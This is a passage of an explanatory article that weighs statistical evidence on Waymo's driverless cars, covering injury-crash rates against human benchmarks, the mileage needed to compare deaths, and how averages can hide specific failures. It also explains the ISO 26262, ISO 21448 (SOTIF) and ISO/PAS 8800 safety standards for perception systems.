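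Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash accounts that the companies had written and, in most cases, partly blacked out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. If junction crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes in general, they become a smaller share of the total. Its results are in the same direction as those of Kusano and colleagues, but they can't show how often the cars crash.

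The size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends on the benchmark. Human drivers there had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles according to IIHS, but 6.71 according to Waymo. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap is probably geographical, since IIHS used the whole urbanised area around the city while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts its cars serve. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a robotaxi downtown should be compared with people driving downtown, but it makes the result depend heavily on a model of local risk. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but would be 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. This comparison is rough, because the two sources also cover different years and count injuries differently.

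Empty cars are another source of bias. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, so there were fewer people to injure, even if the driving was no better. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars may explain some of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the reduction in these crashes.

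Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re led two studies of liability claims, which other people make against a driver for damage or injury. Waymo took part in both. The first study covered 3.8 million miles, and three of its six authors also worked on Waymo's 2024 crash-rate paper. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo (2024) reports that the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking. Claims reflect who was legally responsible, so these results are better evidence about crashes Waymo's cars caused than about all the crashes they were in.

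Professional drivers might be a tougher standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services in San Francisco, but its data covered only about one million driverless Waymo miles.

Estimates of the size of Waymo's advantage vary by method, but all the large comparisons show one. It is reasonable to conclude that its cars have substantially fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets where they operate. This conclusion doesn't extend to other companies' software, or to Waymo's own cars in a new city with snow.

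### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that the same method needs far more driving. Suppose that human driving causes r deaths per mile and a fleet is exactly as dangerous. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

e^(−rn)

To have 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be no more than 5%, so n must be at least ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. A commonly used American figure for r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes n about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At 1.4, n is about 214 million miles.

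Waymo's cars had driven more than 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. They were driving about 2 million miles a week in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area alone, so the fleet must have passed 275 million miles in July. At the same pace, it would have passed 310 million by late November.

But the record includes deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a second case from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. Neither account suggests that the Waymo car caused the death. But the benchmark counts crashes regardless of fault, so a consistent comparison has to include both.

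The result depends on whether the benchmark counts deaths or vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The 1.09 figure counts deaths, but a two-car crash that kills one person involves two vehicles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is closer to a fleet's record, which counts the crashes its vehicles are involved in. The table gives the distance needed for 95% confidence under each benchmark.

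| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles | Benchmark of 2.2 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 136 million miles |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 285 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 350 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo would be far short of the target on the first benchmark but would probably have passed it on the second by late November. A third fatal crash would leave it short of the second target again. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its category for serious injury or death is the best substitute, and a reduction from 58 crashes to 3 is unlikely to be luck.

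Waymo has also tried to estimate its software's effect on deaths without waiting for its cars to drive more miles. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own product in a simulation it built.

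Every calculation here also assumes that the risk per mile stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. The total combines miles from many releases, so a new release could be more dangerous than the average for months before the combined figures showed it.

### How a good average can hide a broken rule

A car can break a rule many times without injuring anyone, so a low injury rate doesn't show that it follows the rules. The school bus incidents, for example, added nothing to Waymo's injury count.

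A dangerous habit can have almost no effect on a fleet's overall crash rate. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 67 injury crashes. It also illegally passes 1,000 school buses, and each pass has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a child. The passes add an expected 0.1 injury crashes a year, which raises the fleet's rate from 0.670 to 0.671 per million miles. That increase would be too small to detect in crash data, even though the fleet would be failing at one of its developers' stated goals about three times a day.

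Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, argues that a car can have a better average than human drivers and still be unsafe. A court does not excuse a driver who runs a red light just because she has gone thirty years without a crash. He and the law professor William Widen want a computer driver to owe other road users the same duty of care in each situation as a human driver does. Koopman also objects to moving risk from one group to another. If a fleet halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians, the average would still improve, though the pedestrians had not agreed to the added risk and might never ride in a robotaxi.

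Teoh and colleagues also argue that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't by itself make a driverless service "safe". Waymo partly agrees. It says that its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, and that it addresses that question before each release in a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by test evidence.

Some reply that total harm matters most, and that strict standards for machines can leave people in more danger. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in a statement reproduced in CDOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected autonomous vehicles to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" the human record. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than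 waiting years for much safer ones.

Teoh and colleagues warn that more robotaxi traffic could offset some of the benefit. By Waymo's figures, though, robotaxis would have to add more than four extra miles for every mile they took over from a human driver before injury crashes increased.

The two positions conflict most directly when a regulator has to decide whether to ground a fleet. If average human drivers took over two million miles of Waymo's driving, there would be about two more injury crashes by the IIHS figures, or six more by Waymo's. That is a good reason not to suspend a whole service over a fault that a narrower measure can contain. Keeping the cars away from school bus routes at certain hours, for example, would add far fewer crashes. But a lower overall crash rate doesn't justify leaving the fault in place, since the company can repair it and keep the lower rate. Koopman's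 argument is therefore stronger as a case for finding and fixing specific failures than for taking the cars off the road.

### Searching for what perception gets wrong

To find such failures before they cause harm, developers need evidence about particular situations. They can write the rule "stop for a school bus", but not a complete description of how one looks to a camera from every angle and in every light. Traditional safety engineering fits this problem badly. The main standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a program that departs from its specification, but a detector that misses a bus in low sun may be working exactly as its developers built it.

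ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is inadequate even when nothing has broken. The inadequacy may be in the specification, for example if nobody decided what the car should do in a flood, or in performance, for example if a sensor or network can't do what the specification requires.

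A triggering condition is something in a driving situation that exposes such a weakness and leads to hazardous behaviour. Suppose a camera-based detector loses contrast in bright light. The triggering condition might be a low sun behind a cyclist on a wet road, and the hazardous behaviour would be failing to brake. Engineers can work forwards from a known weakness to the situations that might expose it, or backwards from a failure in testing to the weakness behind it. They can then add a sensor, change how the car responds when its view is poor, or remove that road from the operational design domain at sunset.

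The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to fix the known hazardous scenarios and test that the fixes work. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with, because nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of. Developers have to look for them by driving on varied roads, simulating unusual combinations and monitoring cars in service. Once they find one, they can work on fixing it. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard leaves developers to define and justify what counts as acceptable.

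Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran this kind of search on Autoware, the open-source system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. Autoware demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving abilities they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios. These results are not evidence about Waymo's software, but they show that outsiders can find hazards without waiting for injuries on public roads.

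It is hard to know when such a search has gone far enough. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next error will have a new cause by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of errors. In an invented example, a million miles of testing produces 500 hazardous perception errors, and 40 of them have causes seen only once. The chance that the next error has a new cause is then about 40/500, or 8%. At that rate, the cars would meet a new cause every 25,000 miles, and a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 80 a week. A team could therefore fix every known problem and still have many left to find. The estimate also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. Waymo's August 2025 release created a new hazard at school buses that miles driven with earlier software could not have revealed.

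ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach and that of ISO 26262 to learned components. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It mainly adds training and test data to the safety work. Developers have to turn a safety goal for the whole car into requirements for the network, and then into requirements for the data.

For a goal such as "don't hit pedestrians", developers might require the detector to find children at 40 metres at dusk, and state a maximum miss rate. The dataset would need enough correctly labelled children at that distance and in that light, and the developers would have to check it for gaps. They would test the network on separate data and report a score specifically for children at dusk. The specification also requires a documented argument that the evidence is sufficient, and monitoring once the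 cars are in use. If the company later retrains the network, it has to consider which old test results still apply.
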